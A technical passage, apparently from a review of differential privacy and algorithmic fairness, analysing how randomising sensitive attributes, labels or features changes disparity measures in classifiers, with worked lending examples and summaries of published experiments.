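The split above judges both sexes by the men's rules, but one could equally well use the women's. In S5 the women's rules approve only people with high incomes, who are 6% of each sex, so the composition effect would be zero and the conditional part 0.40. Kitagawa averaged the two groups, which gives a composition effect of −0.24 and a conditional part of 0.64. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this choice changes the conclusion. It divided data on intensive-care patients into 139 overlapping or separate subsets and split the difference in death rates between men and women both ways. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer model, though most of these reversals were not statistically significant. The paper finds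 no general way to choose the reference group and recommends reporting both versions.

With noise on A, both groups end up with the rule of the group with the larger margin. The men's rules gave the right prediction for S5 because the men's margin of +0.14 is larger in size than the women's −0.10. Suppose that three of the 17 middle-income men who repaid had defaulted. The men's margin would be +0.08, and the baseline model would make the same decisions as before, with the same disparity of 0.40. But the women's margin would now be the larger, so below ε = ln(0.10/0.08) = 0.22 the lender would refuse everyone with a middle income and approve only 3 men and 3 women. Changing the outcomes of three customers in a hundred changes the disparity under heavy noise from −0.48 to zero. No woman would gain a loan, and 20 men would lose theirs, 14 of whom would have repaid.

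In many data sets the men's margin will be larger at some profiles and the women's at others. Neither version of the split then predicts the result exactly, and one has to work out the change in disparity for each profile. The disparity falls by P(x | 0) if noise leads the lender to approve women with features x whom it used to refuse, and by P(x | 1) if noise leads it to refuse men with features x whom it used to approve.

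S6, another of the paper's synthetic data sets, illustrates this. The baseline model approves all the men but approves women at only two of the five profiles, for a disparity of 0.68. When ε falls below 1.79, the lender begins to approve women at a third profile, and the disparity drops to 0.50. Below 1.39, it begins to refuse men at another profile, where the women's record is bad enough to outweigh the men's, and the disparity drops to 0.35. Below 0.34, it approves women at one more profile, and the disparity drops to 0.07. The disparity remains positive because the lender now refuses everyone at one profile, which 21% of the women and 15% of the men have.

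### The theorem for dependent features

In S6 every step moved the disparity in the same direction, and Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove essentially this for dependent features. If men have a higher repayment rate than women at some profile, noise does not increase the disparity. If women have a higher rate at some profile, noise does not decrease it. If the rates are equal at every profile, noise does not change it.

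Like the theorem for independent features, this one relies on uniform discrimination, meaning that the repayment rate never favours men at some profiles and women at others. Under this assumption, no woman gets approval at a profile where a man would not, so the noise can only make the two kinds of change just described, both of which lower the disparity. If the assumption failed, some steps would raise the disparity and others would lower it.

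A weaker assumption is enough for this argument. The lender's decision depends only on whether repayers are in the majority, so women can have the higher repayment rate at some profiles, as long as there is no profile at which the lender approves women and refuses men. The German credit data violate uniform discrimination but satisfy this weaker condition on the one feature that Makhlouf and Arcolezi examined. With many features, though, either condition has to hold for every combination of their values, and checking one feature gives little evidence that it does.

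This inequality only bounds the new disparity from above, whereas the result for independent features keeps it between zero and the old disparity. In S5 the inequality guarantees a disparity of at most 0.40, and −0.48 satisfies that bound, so the theorem does not limit the size of the gap.

The disparity in the noisy labels does not give such a limit either. In S5, 46% of men and 40% of women repaid. At ε = 0.3, the gap in repayment rates between reported men and reported women shrinks from six percentage points to less than one, while the classifier's disparity grows from 0.40 to 0.48. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's theorem connecting the two disparities applies to neither S1 nor S5. This time the groups are equal in size, as the theorem requires, but the lender approves 26 people before the noise and 70 after it, when only 43 repaid.

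Because very heavy noise has the same effect as deleting the sex column, S5 is also an example of a deletion that makes the approval rates more unequal. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives a possible real example. Insurers in the European Union have had to ignore sex when setting premiums since December 2012, and the difference between what men and women pay later grew. Premiums are not yes-or-no decisions, though, and other things may have changed in those years. The paper also constructs an example in which a bank that ignores A makes both groups and itself worse off. The bank's other feature means different things for the two groups, so without A the bank cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones and finds lending too risky.

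### Does the equal opportunity theorem have any content?

For the equal opportunity gap, Makhlouf and Arcolezi state a result that looks much stronger. The gap after noise always lies between zero and the original gap, whether or not the other features reveal sex. They assume that the label is reliable, by which they mean that it is independent of A given the features:

$$\Pr[Y=1\mid X=x,A=1]=\Pr[Y=1\mid X=x,A=0]\quad\text{for every }x.$$

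In the lender's case, the assumption requires men and women with the same features to repay equally often. Repayers are then a majority among men with features x exactly when they are a majority among women with features x, so the baseline model makes the same decision for both and does not use the sex column. Randomising that column does not create a difference in repayment rates between men and women with the same features, so the obfuscated-data model makes the same decisions as the baseline. The theorem is therefore true only because the fairness gap is the same before and after noise, and noise can never shrink the gap under the assumption.

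The proof in the paper's appendix does describe a gap that shrinks, because it uses a different condition. At one step it replaces the distribution of features among male repayers, and among female repayers, with the distribution among all repayers, on the grounds that the label is reliable. But a reliable label does not make these distributions equal. Suppose that 80% of customers with x = 1 repay and 40% of those with x = 0, whatever their sex, and that 80% of men but only 50% of women have x = 1. The label is reliable in the required sense. The lender approves everyone with x = 1, which covers 64 of every 72 men who would repay and 40 of every 60 such women. The equal opportunity gap is therefore 0.22 at any ε, whereas the proof's formula would make it zero.

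The proof requires the men and women who repay to have the same distribution of features, P(x | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(x | Y = 1, A = 0). Under this condition the equal opportunity gap is a weighted average of the conditional disparities, with the same weights for both sexes, so the argument for statistical disparity with independent features also applies here. The theorem therefore holds under this condition, which differs from the stated assumption.

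The appendix includes another synthetic data set, S7, which Makhlouf and Arcolezi give as an example that satisfies their assumption. It has these frequencies per 100 customers.

| x | Men: repaid / defaulted | Women: repaid / defaulted | Baseline model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 9 | men only |
| 1 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 4 | both |
| 2 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 6 | neither |
| 3 | 6 / 2 | 6 / 2 | both |
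| 4 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 12 | men only |

The label is not reliable in the stated sense. At x = 0 every man repaid but only 36% of the women did. The repayers, however, are distributed identically in the two groups, so S7 meets the condition that the proof uses. (It breaks uniform discrimination as well, since women have the higher repayment rate at x = 1, but the lender never approves a woman where it would refuse a man.)

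The baseline model approves 23 of the 27 men and 13 of the 27 women who would repay, a gap of 0.37. Below ε = 0.34, the lender refuses everyone with x = 4, and the gap is 0.19. Below ε = 0.22, it also approves everyone with x = 0, and the gap is zero. The statistical disparity falls from 0.46 to 0.10 but not to zero, because the two sexes' features differ when defaulters are included.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi say the equal opportunity gaps reverse in S3 and S5 because their assumption fails, but it also fails in S7, where no reversal occurs. The difference is that in S3 and S5 three of the 23 men who repaid have a low income, while none of the 20 women who repaid do. This small mismatch produces the small reversed gap of −0.13. Real data will seldom be free of such a mismatch. If men and women in general have different occupations, the men and women who repay their loans probably do too, so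 equal opportunity avoids reversal in only slightly more cases than statistical disparity, although the reversed gap may well be smaller.

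## Theory: noise on the other features and on the labels

An obfuscation scheme can also leave the sex column unchanged and flip labels or add noise to a feature such as income. With plenty of data, flipping labels does not change the decisions of a lender that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Adding noise to a feature can make the same lender treat men and women differently when it previously treated them alike.

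### Flipped labels leave the majority in place

A lender normally knows who repaid its own loans, but it might ask customers whether they repaid loans elsewhere, and the app could randomise that answer. Suppose the app keeps the true answer with probability p and flips it otherwise, whatever the customer's sex and features. A customer with features x and sex a then reports having repaid with probability

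$$\Pr[Y'=1\mid x,a]=p\Pr[Y=1\mid x,a]+(1-p)\Pr[Y=0\mid x,a]=(2p-1)\Pr[Y=1\mid x,a]+(1-p).$$

If the true chance of repayment is one half, the noisy chance is also one half. If the true chance is above one half, the noisy chance is too, but it is closer to one half. A cut-off of one half therefore gives the same decisions on noisy labels as on true ones.

The margins from the majority-vote model show why this noise is milder than noise on sex. Randomising sex mixes the two groups' cells, whereas flipping labels leaves everyone in the right cell, so that

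$$\Delta'(x,a)=(2p-1)\,\Delta(x,a),$$

and the margin shrinks without changing sign. In data set S5, the margin for middle-income women goes from −0.10 to −0.046 at ε = 1, and the lender still refuses them. The disparity stays at 0.40 however small ε becomes, as long as it is above zero. The result holds even if men and women choose different privacy budgets, provided that each person's "repaid" and "defaulted" are equally likely to flip.

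Real training algorithms do not count votes in cells, but a similar result covers many of them. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) contains the same formula and proves that a model flexible enough to represent any decision rule reaches the same accuracy on true labels whether it trains on true labels or flipped ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and covers the usual training objectives. For more than two classes, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes an equivalent guarantee for symmetric loss functions, whose penalties for any one prediction add up to the same total across all possible labels.

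### The cost in data

The margin keeps its sign but becomes harder to detect. At ε = 1 it shrinks to 0.46 of its original size, while the random variation in the counts stays about the same. When the true chance of repayment is close to one half, the lender needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many records to be equally sure which outcome is more common.

| ε | Margin, as a share of its original size | Records needed, relative to true labels |
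|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 0.46 | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 400 times |

A group with few records suffers most from this. Suppose that 1,000 men and 50 women in the training data share a profile, and that 60% of both men and women with this profile repay in the long run. With true labels, most of the 50 women default by chance in about 6% of samples, and the lender then refuses women with this profile. With labels flipped at ε = 1, the lender sees a majority of defaulters among them in about 21% of samples. For the men, this almost never happens with true labels and happens in about one in 700 samples with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the lender would need records of roughly 250 women with this profile to bring their risk of refusal back to 6%.

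The errors don't always hurt the smaller group. If only 40% of these people repaid, the same errors would get women loans that men do not get. Flipped labels push decisions about small groups towards a coin toss, which lowers approval rates where most people repay and raises them where most default. A model that also learns about women from similar men's records would make fewer such errors.

The factor 1/(2p − 1)² also follows from a general result in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015). Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a learner who knows the noise probabilities can correct the training objective so that its average on noisy data equals the original average on clean data. If the original objective scores a right decision as −1 and a wrong one as +1, the corrected scores are up to 1/(2p − 1) times as large. Their bound on the error grows in proportion to the size of the scores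 and shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the lender needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many records to obtain the same bound.

Learning takes far more data when the features are randomised as well as the labels. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast the best possible method can reduce its worst-case excess error, meaning its error above that of the ideal classifier. With N records and ε below 1, randomising only the labels makes the data worth about Nε² records, up to a constant, but the excess error still falls with more data at the same rate as without privacy. If the features are private too, it falls at a slower rate. With ten features and a chance of repayment that changes smoothly with them and is seldom close to one half (β = 1, γ = 1 and d = 10 in the paper), the formulas imply that halving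 the excess error takes 64 times the data when only the labels are private and about 2,000 times when the features are too. These are worst cases over a broad class of problems, and the paper does not treat demographic groups separately.

### Other cut-offs

Many lenders do not use a cut-off of one half. If a default costs a little more than twice what a good loan earns, the lender should require a 70% chance of repayment. A lender that trains on flipped labels and applies the 70% cut-off without correction is in effect requiring a true chance of

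$$\frac{c-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

with c = 0.7, which is 93% at ε = 1. If it had asked for 80%, it would approve nobody, because a customer who is certain to repay still reports having repaid only 73% of the time. Cut-offs below one half move the other way, so a lender willing to accept a 30% chance would in effect accept 7%.

This shift can create a disparity where none existed. Suppose that 50% of men have a 95% chance of repaying, 20% have an 80% chance and 30% have a 50% chance. Among women, the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%. With true labels and a 70% cut-off, the lender approves 70% of each sex. With flipped labels at ε = 1, it approves only the people with a 95% chance, who are half of the men and a fifth of the women, so the statistical disparity rises from zero to 0.30. Different privacy budgets can also create inequality. If men choose ε = 3 and women ε = 1, the uncorrected 70% cut-off becomes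 72% for men and 93% for women, so women face a stricter standard because they chose more privacy.

Because the lender knows p, it can correct for the noise by converting its cut-off with the label-flip formula. Requiring a noisy chance of 59% instead of 70% restores all the original decisions, apart from sampling error.

When the two labels have different flip probabilities, even the one-half cut-off moves, and *FairRR* (2024) uses this to make a classifier fairer. Suppose the lender keeps all the men's labels and all the women's "repaid" labels, but changes 20% of the women's "defaulted" labels to "repaid". A woman's noisy chance of repayment is then 0.8 times her true chance plus 0.2, which reaches one half when the true chance is 37.5%. Ordinary training on these labels therefore gives women a lower cut-off than men. *FairRR* calculates the flip probabilities that produce the most accurate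 classifier within a chosen limit on unfairness, as measured by demographic parity, equal opportunity or the gap in false positive rates. The labels in this example give no local differential privacy, because every woman still labelled "defaulted" certainly defaulted.

### Models that are not flexible enough

The guarantee at one half requires a flexible model. Van Rooyen and colleagues restate a theorem by Long and Servedio (2010) about linear models, such as logistic regression. For any non-zero rate of label flipping, there is a data set that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which a linear model trained on the flipped labels does no better than guessing. The standard objectives for such models penalise confident errors heavily. A record far from the boundary with a flipped label is penalised as a confident error, and training may move the boundary a long way to reduce the penalty.

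This theorem suggests how flipped labels could change group fairness even with unlimited data, although it does not concern groups. If most of the records far from the boundary belong to men, the men's records will largely determine where the boundary moves, and women close to the boundary may get different decisions. Van Rooyen and colleagues offer two remedies. One is an objective that flipped labels do not affect in this way, and the other is strong regularisation, which keeps the model's weights small and makes most standard learners robust to the noise.

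### Noise on a feature makes the model lean on group membership

The next example is an illustrative calculation that does not come from any paper. Suppose the lender has a single financial score X for each customer, and customers repay if X is above zero and default otherwise. The score is normally distributed with variance 1 in each group, with a mean of +0.5 for men and −0.5 for women. There are equal numbers of men and women, and the lender knows each customer's true sex.

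The baseline model approves anyone with X above zero. It makes no mistakes, so its true positive and false positive gaps are both zero. It approves 69% of men and 31% of women, a statistical disparity of 0.38. It ignores the sex column, because a man and a woman with the same X always have the same outcome.

Now the app adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to every training score, so the lender receives Z = X + noise. A reported score of 0.3 no longer settles whether the customer's true score is positive. If the report comes from a man, the chance that he repaid is 71%, since men's true scores are mostly positive. If it comes from a woman, her true score was probably lower than the report, and the chance is 44%. The lender's best estimate of the true score lies halfway between the report and the average for the customer's sex:

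$$E[X\mid Z,A]=\tfrac12 Z+\tfrac12\mu_A,\qquad \mu_1=+0.5,\quad \mu_0=-0.5.$$

The most accurate rule on the noisy data approves a customer when this estimate is above zero, which means a reported score above −0.5 for men and above +0.5 for women. The lender then applies these cut-offs to new applicants whose true scores it knows. It approves 84% of men and 16% of women, so the disparity rises to 0.68. All the men who would repay get loans, but only 51% of the women who would repay do. Among applicants who would default, 49% of the men and none of the women get loans. Both error-rate gaps rise from zero to 0.49.

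| Training data | Test data | Statistical disparity | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score and sex | True score | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy score and sex | True score | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Noisy score and sex | Noisy score | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Noisy score only | True score | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy score only | Noisy score | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

More noise widens the approval gap. With noise of variance s², the cut-offs are −s²/2 for men and +s²/2 for women, so at s² = 4 the lender approves 99% of men and 1% of women. The baseline's disparity was all composition. With noise of variance 1, the composition effect is slightly smaller, at 0.34, and a new conditional disparity of 0.34 accounts for the rest. Makhlouf and Arcolezi proved that noise on the sensitive attribute cannot open a gap between two people with the same features, but here noise on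 a feature does so for men and women with the same true score between −0.5 and +0.5, a range that includes about a third of each sex.

Deleting the sex column would prevent this harm completely. The model trained on noisy scores alone puts its cut-off at zero, as the baseline did. This exact result depends on the symmetry of the example. With more men than women, the single cut-off would fall below zero and some people who would default would get loans, but both sexes would still face the same cut-off. In S5, by contrast, deleting the column made approval rates more unequal, so whether to delete it depends on where the noise is.

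A lender that knows how much noise the app adds can also correct for it. With unlimited data, it can recover the relationship between true scores and repayment, find that sex doesn't help predict repayment once the true score is accounted for, and return to a disparity of 0.38.

### The same mechanism in the economics of discrimination

Economists have known this mechanism since the early 1970s under the name of statistical discrimination. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described an employer who cannot observe workers' skill and has only a test score, which equals skill plus random error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate of skill as

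$$\hat q=(1-\gamma)\,\alpha+\gamma\,y,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{skill})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{skill})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})},$$

where y is the worker's score and α is the average skill of the worker's group. The less reliable the test, the smaller γ becomes and the more the group average counts. The lender's estimate in the example is this formula with γ = ½. Privacy noise acts as the error in the test, except that someone adds it on purpose.

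Aigner and Cain argued that Phelps had not described economic discrimination. In their view, discrimination between groups requires average pay out of proportion to average productivity, and Phelps's employer pays each group, on average, in line with its productivity. They concluded that theories like Phelps's probably do not explain most discrimination in labour markets. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes the dispute as one between an individual-level definition of discrimination, which compares two workers, and a group-level one, which compares average wages.

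Their defence of the employer holds only if the employer has nothing better than the noisy score. In the example, a lender that receives only noisy scores from new applicants gains accuracy by using their sex, judging 79% of them correctly instead of 77%. If the lender knows applicants' true scores, the same rule judges 85% correctly, while ignoring sex would give 100%. The defence therefore fails when the lender is tested on clean data, because its reliance on sex is then left over from training and costs it money.

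Equal noise can also make scores less reliable for one group than for another. If men's scores have a variance of 1 and women's a variance of 0.25, noise of variance 1 makes the reliability γ equal to 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women. A woman far above her group's average then loses more of her advantage than a man equally far above his.

Khani and Liang (2019) prove the same effect for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. Adding the same noise to everyone's features makes a model put weight on group membership, even when the true relationship does not involve it and the data are unlimited. With a single feature, the weight is (1 − γ) times the difference between the group averages, multiplied by the feature's true effect. In the lender's example, a model predicting the score X would give sex a weight of ½ × 1 = 0.5, which matches the distance between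 the two groups' estimates at the same report.

A regression model of this kind still predicts the right average for each group. The noise pulls individual predictions towards the group average, so the two groups' predictions overlap less. A yes-or-no cut-off between the two averages then produces a larger gap in approvals. Comparing only the average predictions would miss this change.

Khani and Liang also added normal noise to the features of three real data sets, which covered crime rates in American communities and the grades of law students and secondary school pupils, but left group membership exact. As the noise increased, the model's weight on group membership rose in the data sets where the groups had different averages. For male and female law students, whose averages were similar, the noise caused no such increase in the gap between groups. Adding normal noise to each feature is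 a standard privacy method, though the experiment was not about privacy. Unlike in the lender's clean test, their model also made its predictions from noisy features.

They also found that the weight on group membership remains after the conditions that produced it have changed. When the two groups' averages become equal, a model trained without the group column immediately treats them equally. A model trained with the column keeps part of the old gap, which shrinks in proportion to one over the number of new batches.

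Broader categories can have a similar effect. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) studies decision rules that treat applicants with different values of a feature alike. When a rule ignores these differences, a decision-maker can choose better applicants by also using group membership, and the resulting rule favours the advantaged group. Merging postcodes or age bands to protect privacy could create the same incentive.

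Excluding the group column protects people less well when decisions also use noisy data. The last row of the table shows a gap of 0.08 in true positive rates even though sex is not an input to the model. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) analyses a decision-maker who has only an imperfect estimate of each applicant's ability, and finds that hiding group membership has no effect on the disparity in its model. Getting more precise information about the group with the lower average can remove the disparity. Privacy noise makes the information less precise, so it works in the opposite direction.

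### Chernoff Information

In the lender's example the groups have different averages, but noise can also affect groups unequally because one group's repayers and defaulters are harder to tell apart. Nichani and colleagues measure this with Chernoff Information. For one group, let P₀ be the distribution of features among people with a negative outcome and P₁ the distribution among people with a positive one. Then

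$$C(P_0,P_1)=-\min_{0<u<1}\log\int P_0(x)^{1-u}P_1(x)^u\,dx.$$

The integral measures the overlap between the two distributions. If the distributions are identical, the integral equals 1 and C is zero. C grows as they overlap less. The best possible classifier for the group has an error rate of at most e^(−C).

The Chernoff Difference is the absolute difference between the two groups' values of C. For normal distributions it has a simple form. Suppose that the average features of positives and negatives are a distance d_P apart in group P and d_Q apart in group Q, and that the features have variance σ² around those averages in P and τ² in Q. After the addition of normal noise with variance η² to every feature, the Chernoff Difference is

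$$\left|\frac{d_P^2}{8(\sigma^2+\eta^2)}-\frac{d_Q^2}{8(\tau^2+\eta^2)}\right|.$$

Noise multiplies group P's term by σ²/(σ² + η²), which has the same form as Phelps's γ. The group whose records cluster more tightly therefore loses a larger share of its separability. The difference between the groups can grow if that group was harder to classify, and shrinks if it was easier to classify.

### Three regimes

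Nichani and colleagues prove that when d_P is at least as large as d_Q, the Chernoff Difference changes in one of three ways as noise increases: it rises to a maximum and then declines; it falls to zero, rises slightly and declines again; or it declines throughout. The table uses the parameters of their one-dimensional examples. The last two columns, which are not in their paper, show the error rate of each group's best classifier on records with that amount of noise.

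| Regime | Noise variance η² | C for group P | C for group Q | Chernoff Difference | Error rate, P | Error rate, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 5.76 | 4.50 | 1.26 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Rising | 1.1 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 3.89 | 0.09% | 8.2% |
| Falling to zero | 0 | 0.42 | 11.52 | 11.10 | 18% | almost 0 |
| Falling to zero | 2.04 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Steady decline | 0 | 5.23 | 0.35 | 4.89 | 0.06% | 20% |
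| Steady decline | 1 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 2.10 | 1.8% | 33% |

In the rising case, d_P = 16.5, σ = 2.43, d_Q = 3.3 and τ = 0.55. Noise of variance 1.1 leaves group P with 84% of its separability and group Q with 22%. Group Q was already slightly harder to classify, so the Chernoff Difference triples and the gap in error rates rises from 0.1 to 8 percentage points.

In the case where the gap falls to zero, d_P = 5.5, σ = 3, d_Q = 2.4 and τ = 0.25. Group Q again has the tightly clustered records, but it starts far ahead. Noise of variance 2.04 reduces its separability to 3% of the original and brings it level with group P. Nichani and colleagues call this "free fairness" because, at some levels of accuracy, the noisy data give a smaller gap between the groups than the clean data. The gap closes because the classifier goes from almost no errors in group Q to one in five, while group P does slightly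 worse than before. The word "free" also depends on their comparison, which trades accuracy for fairness only by changing the cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Anyone who has the clean features could add the same noise to them and get the same result, so the noise makes no new result possible.

The steady decline shows a problem with the measure. The Chernoff Difference falls by more than half while the gap between the two groups' error rates widens from 20 percentage points to 32. In these examples each group's error rate is the same for positive and negative people, so the equal opportunity gap grows by the same amount. Nichani and colleagues explain that their measure compares error rates on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the groups become more alike, as group Q's error rate goes from over 300 times group P's to 18 times. A person refused a loan is more likely to care about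 the difference in percentage points. With much more noise that gap narrows too, to 24 points at η² = 10.

### Noisy tests and separate classifiers

The Chernoff Difference after noise describes how well a classifier can do on noisy features. Nichani and colleagues do not say that they test on unaltered features, and in their Gaussian examples the result depends on whether the test features are noisy. Within each group, positives and negatives are equally common and have the same variance, so the best cut-off is halfway between their averages. Noise with a mean of zero does not move those averages, so with unlimited data the obfuscated-data model is identical to the baseline model. On clean test data, the noise therefore changes nothing in any of the three regimes. The regimes apply to a lender that also receives noisy features from its new applicants.

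Assuming that both outcomes are equally common in each group also rules out the mechanism in the lender's example. There, 69% of men and 31% of women repaid, so knowing an applicant's sex helped the lender interpret a noisy score. If half of each group had repaid, sex alone would not have predicted repayment.

Nichani and colleagues also train a separate classifier for each group, reasoning that a sufficiently flexible model with access to group membership ends up with separate rules anyway. A lender that may not use sex, or that uses a simple model, has to compromise between the groups. In the rising case, before any noise, the best single cut-off is about 2.7. It wrongly approves 14% of group P's negatives and wrongly refuses 2% of group Q's positives. Group P is easier to classify with separate models, but it has the higher error rate with the single cut-off. Using separate classifiers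 also leaves out errors from noise in the group column.

Nichani and colleagues measure privacy by the noise variance, so their theory does not tie the results to a particular privacy guarantee. The basic guarantee they cite requires a noise variance of about 94 for ε close to 1, if records have length at most 1 and the guarantee fails with probability 10⁻⁵. In the rising case the data span more than 16 units, so the same guarantee would need a variance in the thousands, whereas the difference peaks at a variance of 1.1. They also cite results showing that much less noise is enough for particular training objectives if the data set is large.

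### Estimates on real data

Features in real data rarely follow normal distributions, so Nichani and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate Chernoff Information from samples. On artificial data where they could check the answer, the estimates were accurate with up to about 20 features and clearly too high with more than 30.

On Adult, they used the six numerical columns and compared men with women. The Chernoff Difference was small and roughly flat as the noise increased, and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence about Adult as a whole, because they left out categorical columns such as occupation and marital status, which probably reveal more about sex. Women in Adult also earn over $50,000 much less often than men, and a difference like that made the lender in the example rely on sex. The Chernoff Difference does not measure this difference,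 because it compares only how separable the outcomes are within each group.

One experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with two artificial groups. The classifier had to tell 3s from 4s in one group and 7s from 9s in the other. Each image was compressed to two numbers, and noise was added to them. The Chernoff Difference fell steadily, and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy became less steep. The experiment is a controlled check of the estimator on real images, but it involves no people or social disadvantage.

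They also tested an American survey of high school students, using five numerical features to predict which students would score in the top half in mathematics. They compared white and Asian students with students from under-represented minorities. The Chernoff Difference was much larger than on Adult. It rose slightly with a little noise and then began to fall, as in the rising regime, but the change was so small that they describe the effect on fairness as minor.

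## Experiments with one or several randomised sensitive attributes

Most of the experimental evidence on randomised sex or race columns comes from three studies that Karima Makhlouf, Héber Arcolezi and Catuscia Palamidessi worked on together. The studies use the same two-model comparison but randomise different numbers of columns, and all three leave the labels and other features unchanged.

| | Makhlouf and Arcolezi | Makhlouf and colleagues | Arcolezi and colleagues |
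|---|---|---|---|
| Columns randomised | one | one, or three to five at once | four at once |
| Real data | Compas, Adult, LSAC, German credit | Compas, Adult | Adult, LSAC, ACSCoverage |
| Model | random forest | random forest | LightGBM |
| Range of ε | 0.5 to 16 | 0.1 to 16 | 0.25 to 50 |
| Runs averaged | 100 | 20 | 20 |

LightGBM also combines many decision trees, but it builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Compas covers 5,915 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the models predict whether a commercial tool rated them a low or high risk of reoffending. LSAC records whether about 20,000 American law students passed the bar exam. German credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. ACSCoverage covers 98,739 Texans, and the models predict who has public health insurance.

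### Randomising one column

Makhlouf and Arcolezi randomised sex in Adult and German credit, and race in Compas and LSAC. Statistical disparity fell slightly in three of the four data sets. The share of favourable labels in the table is a sum of frequencies they published.

| Data set | Favourable labels | Statistical disparity | Whose approval rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82% | fell slightly | women's rose |
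| LSAC | 94% | 0.13 to 0.09 | black candidates' rose |
| Compas | 24% | 0.21 to 0.15 | non-black defendants' fell |
| German credit | 71% | no stable trend | women's rose slightly |

On Adult, the approval rate for women rose from 91% to 93% and their true positive rate from 96% to 99%, while the rates for men did not change even at ε = 0.5. The baseline disparity was at most 0.09, since no more than 100% of men can be approved, and the noise removed about 0.02 of it. The effect was larger among people with little education, where the gap between men and women fell from 0.39 to 0.22. This group makes up only 13% of the records.

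Compas was a case of levelling down. About six in every hundred non-black defendants lost a low-risk prediction, and black defendants gained nothing.

These results fit the rule of thumb that links the direction of the change to the share of favourable labels, which was only a quarter on Compas and much higher on the other three data sets. However, the comparison covers only four data sets, and they differ in many other ways.

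At the strongest noise, a disparity of 0.15 remained on Compas and 0.09 on LSAC. The composition effect is the likely reason. For example, the number of previous convictions received no noise and is distributed differently among black and non-black defendants.

### The German credit exception

On the German credit dataset, the disparity rose and fell as ε changed. Makhlouf and Arcolezi attribute this to the fact that uniform discrimination does not hold, and they use credit history as an example. The values in the table below are per 100 applicants.

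| Credit history | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Critical account (late payments or defaults) | 23 repaid, 6 defaulted (79%) | 8 repaid, 1 defaulted (89%) |
| Repaid duly in the past | 27 repaid, 13 defaulted (68%) | 13 repaid, 9 defaulted (59%) |

Women repaid more often than men among applicants with a critical account and less often among those with a good history, so the assumption fails. But these four combinations of sex and credit history alone cannot explain the unstable trend. Most applicants in each one repaid, so a lender following the majority would approve everyone at every noise level, and the disparity would stay at zero.

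The assumption may well fail in a more damaging way once all the other columns are included, with the lender approving only the men at some profiles and only the women at others. Noise could then raise the disparity at some values of ε and lower it at others. Credit history may also be a poor column to judge by, as Makhlouf and Arcolezi concede. In this data set, people with a critical account repaid more often (82%) than people with a good history (65%), the reverse of what a lender would expect.

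The size of the data set probably matters too. Each run tests on 200 people, of whom about 62 are women, so chance alone moves the measured disparity by five or six percentage points from one run to the next. Averaging over 100 runs reduces this variation to roughly half a point, but every run draws on the same 1,000 applicants, and a different 1,000 could give a different curve.

### Randomising several columns

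To make it harder to infer a customer's sex from the rest of the record, a lender may also randomise marital status, age and other proxies. Makhlouf and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Separate randomisation gives each column a share of the total ε and its own independent randomised response. Joint randomisation treats a whole combination, such as "woman, married, aged 30", as a single value and either reports it truthfully or replaces it with another combination chosen at random.

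They compared both with randomising the group column alone, on Compas, Adult and an artificial data set of 100,000 records in which the group influences the outcome directly and through another feature. Randomising more columns removed more disparity. On one data set, randomising the group column alone lowered the statistical disparity from 0.23 to 0.15, and randomising several columns jointly lowered it to zero. On another, the disparity disappeared at ε = 0.1 with one randomised column, but with several it disappeared at ε = 2, which adds less noise.

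The gaps in true positive and false positive rates shrank in the same way. The gaps in accuracy and in precision (the share of approved people who deserved approval) stayed the same or grew. Makhlouf and colleagues expected this, because strong noise makes a classifier less accurate, usually more so for one group than the other.

Makhlouf and colleagues attribute the advantage of randomising several columns to proxies. Adding noise to sex alone leaves the composition effect in place, whereas adding noise to the proxies gives the lender less reason to prefer profiles that are more common among men.

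In data set S4, no amount of noise on sex changes the disparity of 0.26. The lender approves only customers with x = 1, and a larger share of men than of women have x = 1. Randomising x as well can remove the disparity, by a calculation that is not in any of the papers. Suppose the lender's app replaces sex with a coin toss and also randomises x. Of every 100 customers, 19 have x = 0, and among them defaulters outnumber repayers by 13. Among the 81 with x = 1, repayers outnumber defaulters by 67. When the privacy budget for x is below ln(67/13) = 1.64, enough repayers are recorded as x = 0 to form a majority of that group, so the lender approves everyone and the disparity is zero.

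The accuracy of the lender's classifier also drops, from 90% to 77%. With any data set, if the app randomises every feature heavily enough, the classifier has no useful information left and gives everyone the same decision. The artificial data of Makhlouf and colleagues has no features other than the three randomised columns, so parity at strong noise was inevitable.

Randomising the proxy without the sex column can increase the disparity. If the app randomises only x in S4, at ε = 2, the lender approves men with x = 0 but still refuses women with x = 0, because the women's record is worse. The disparity rises from 0.26 to 0.32. All the multi-column experiments randomise the group column, so they do not test this case.

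### Why one ε means different amounts of noise

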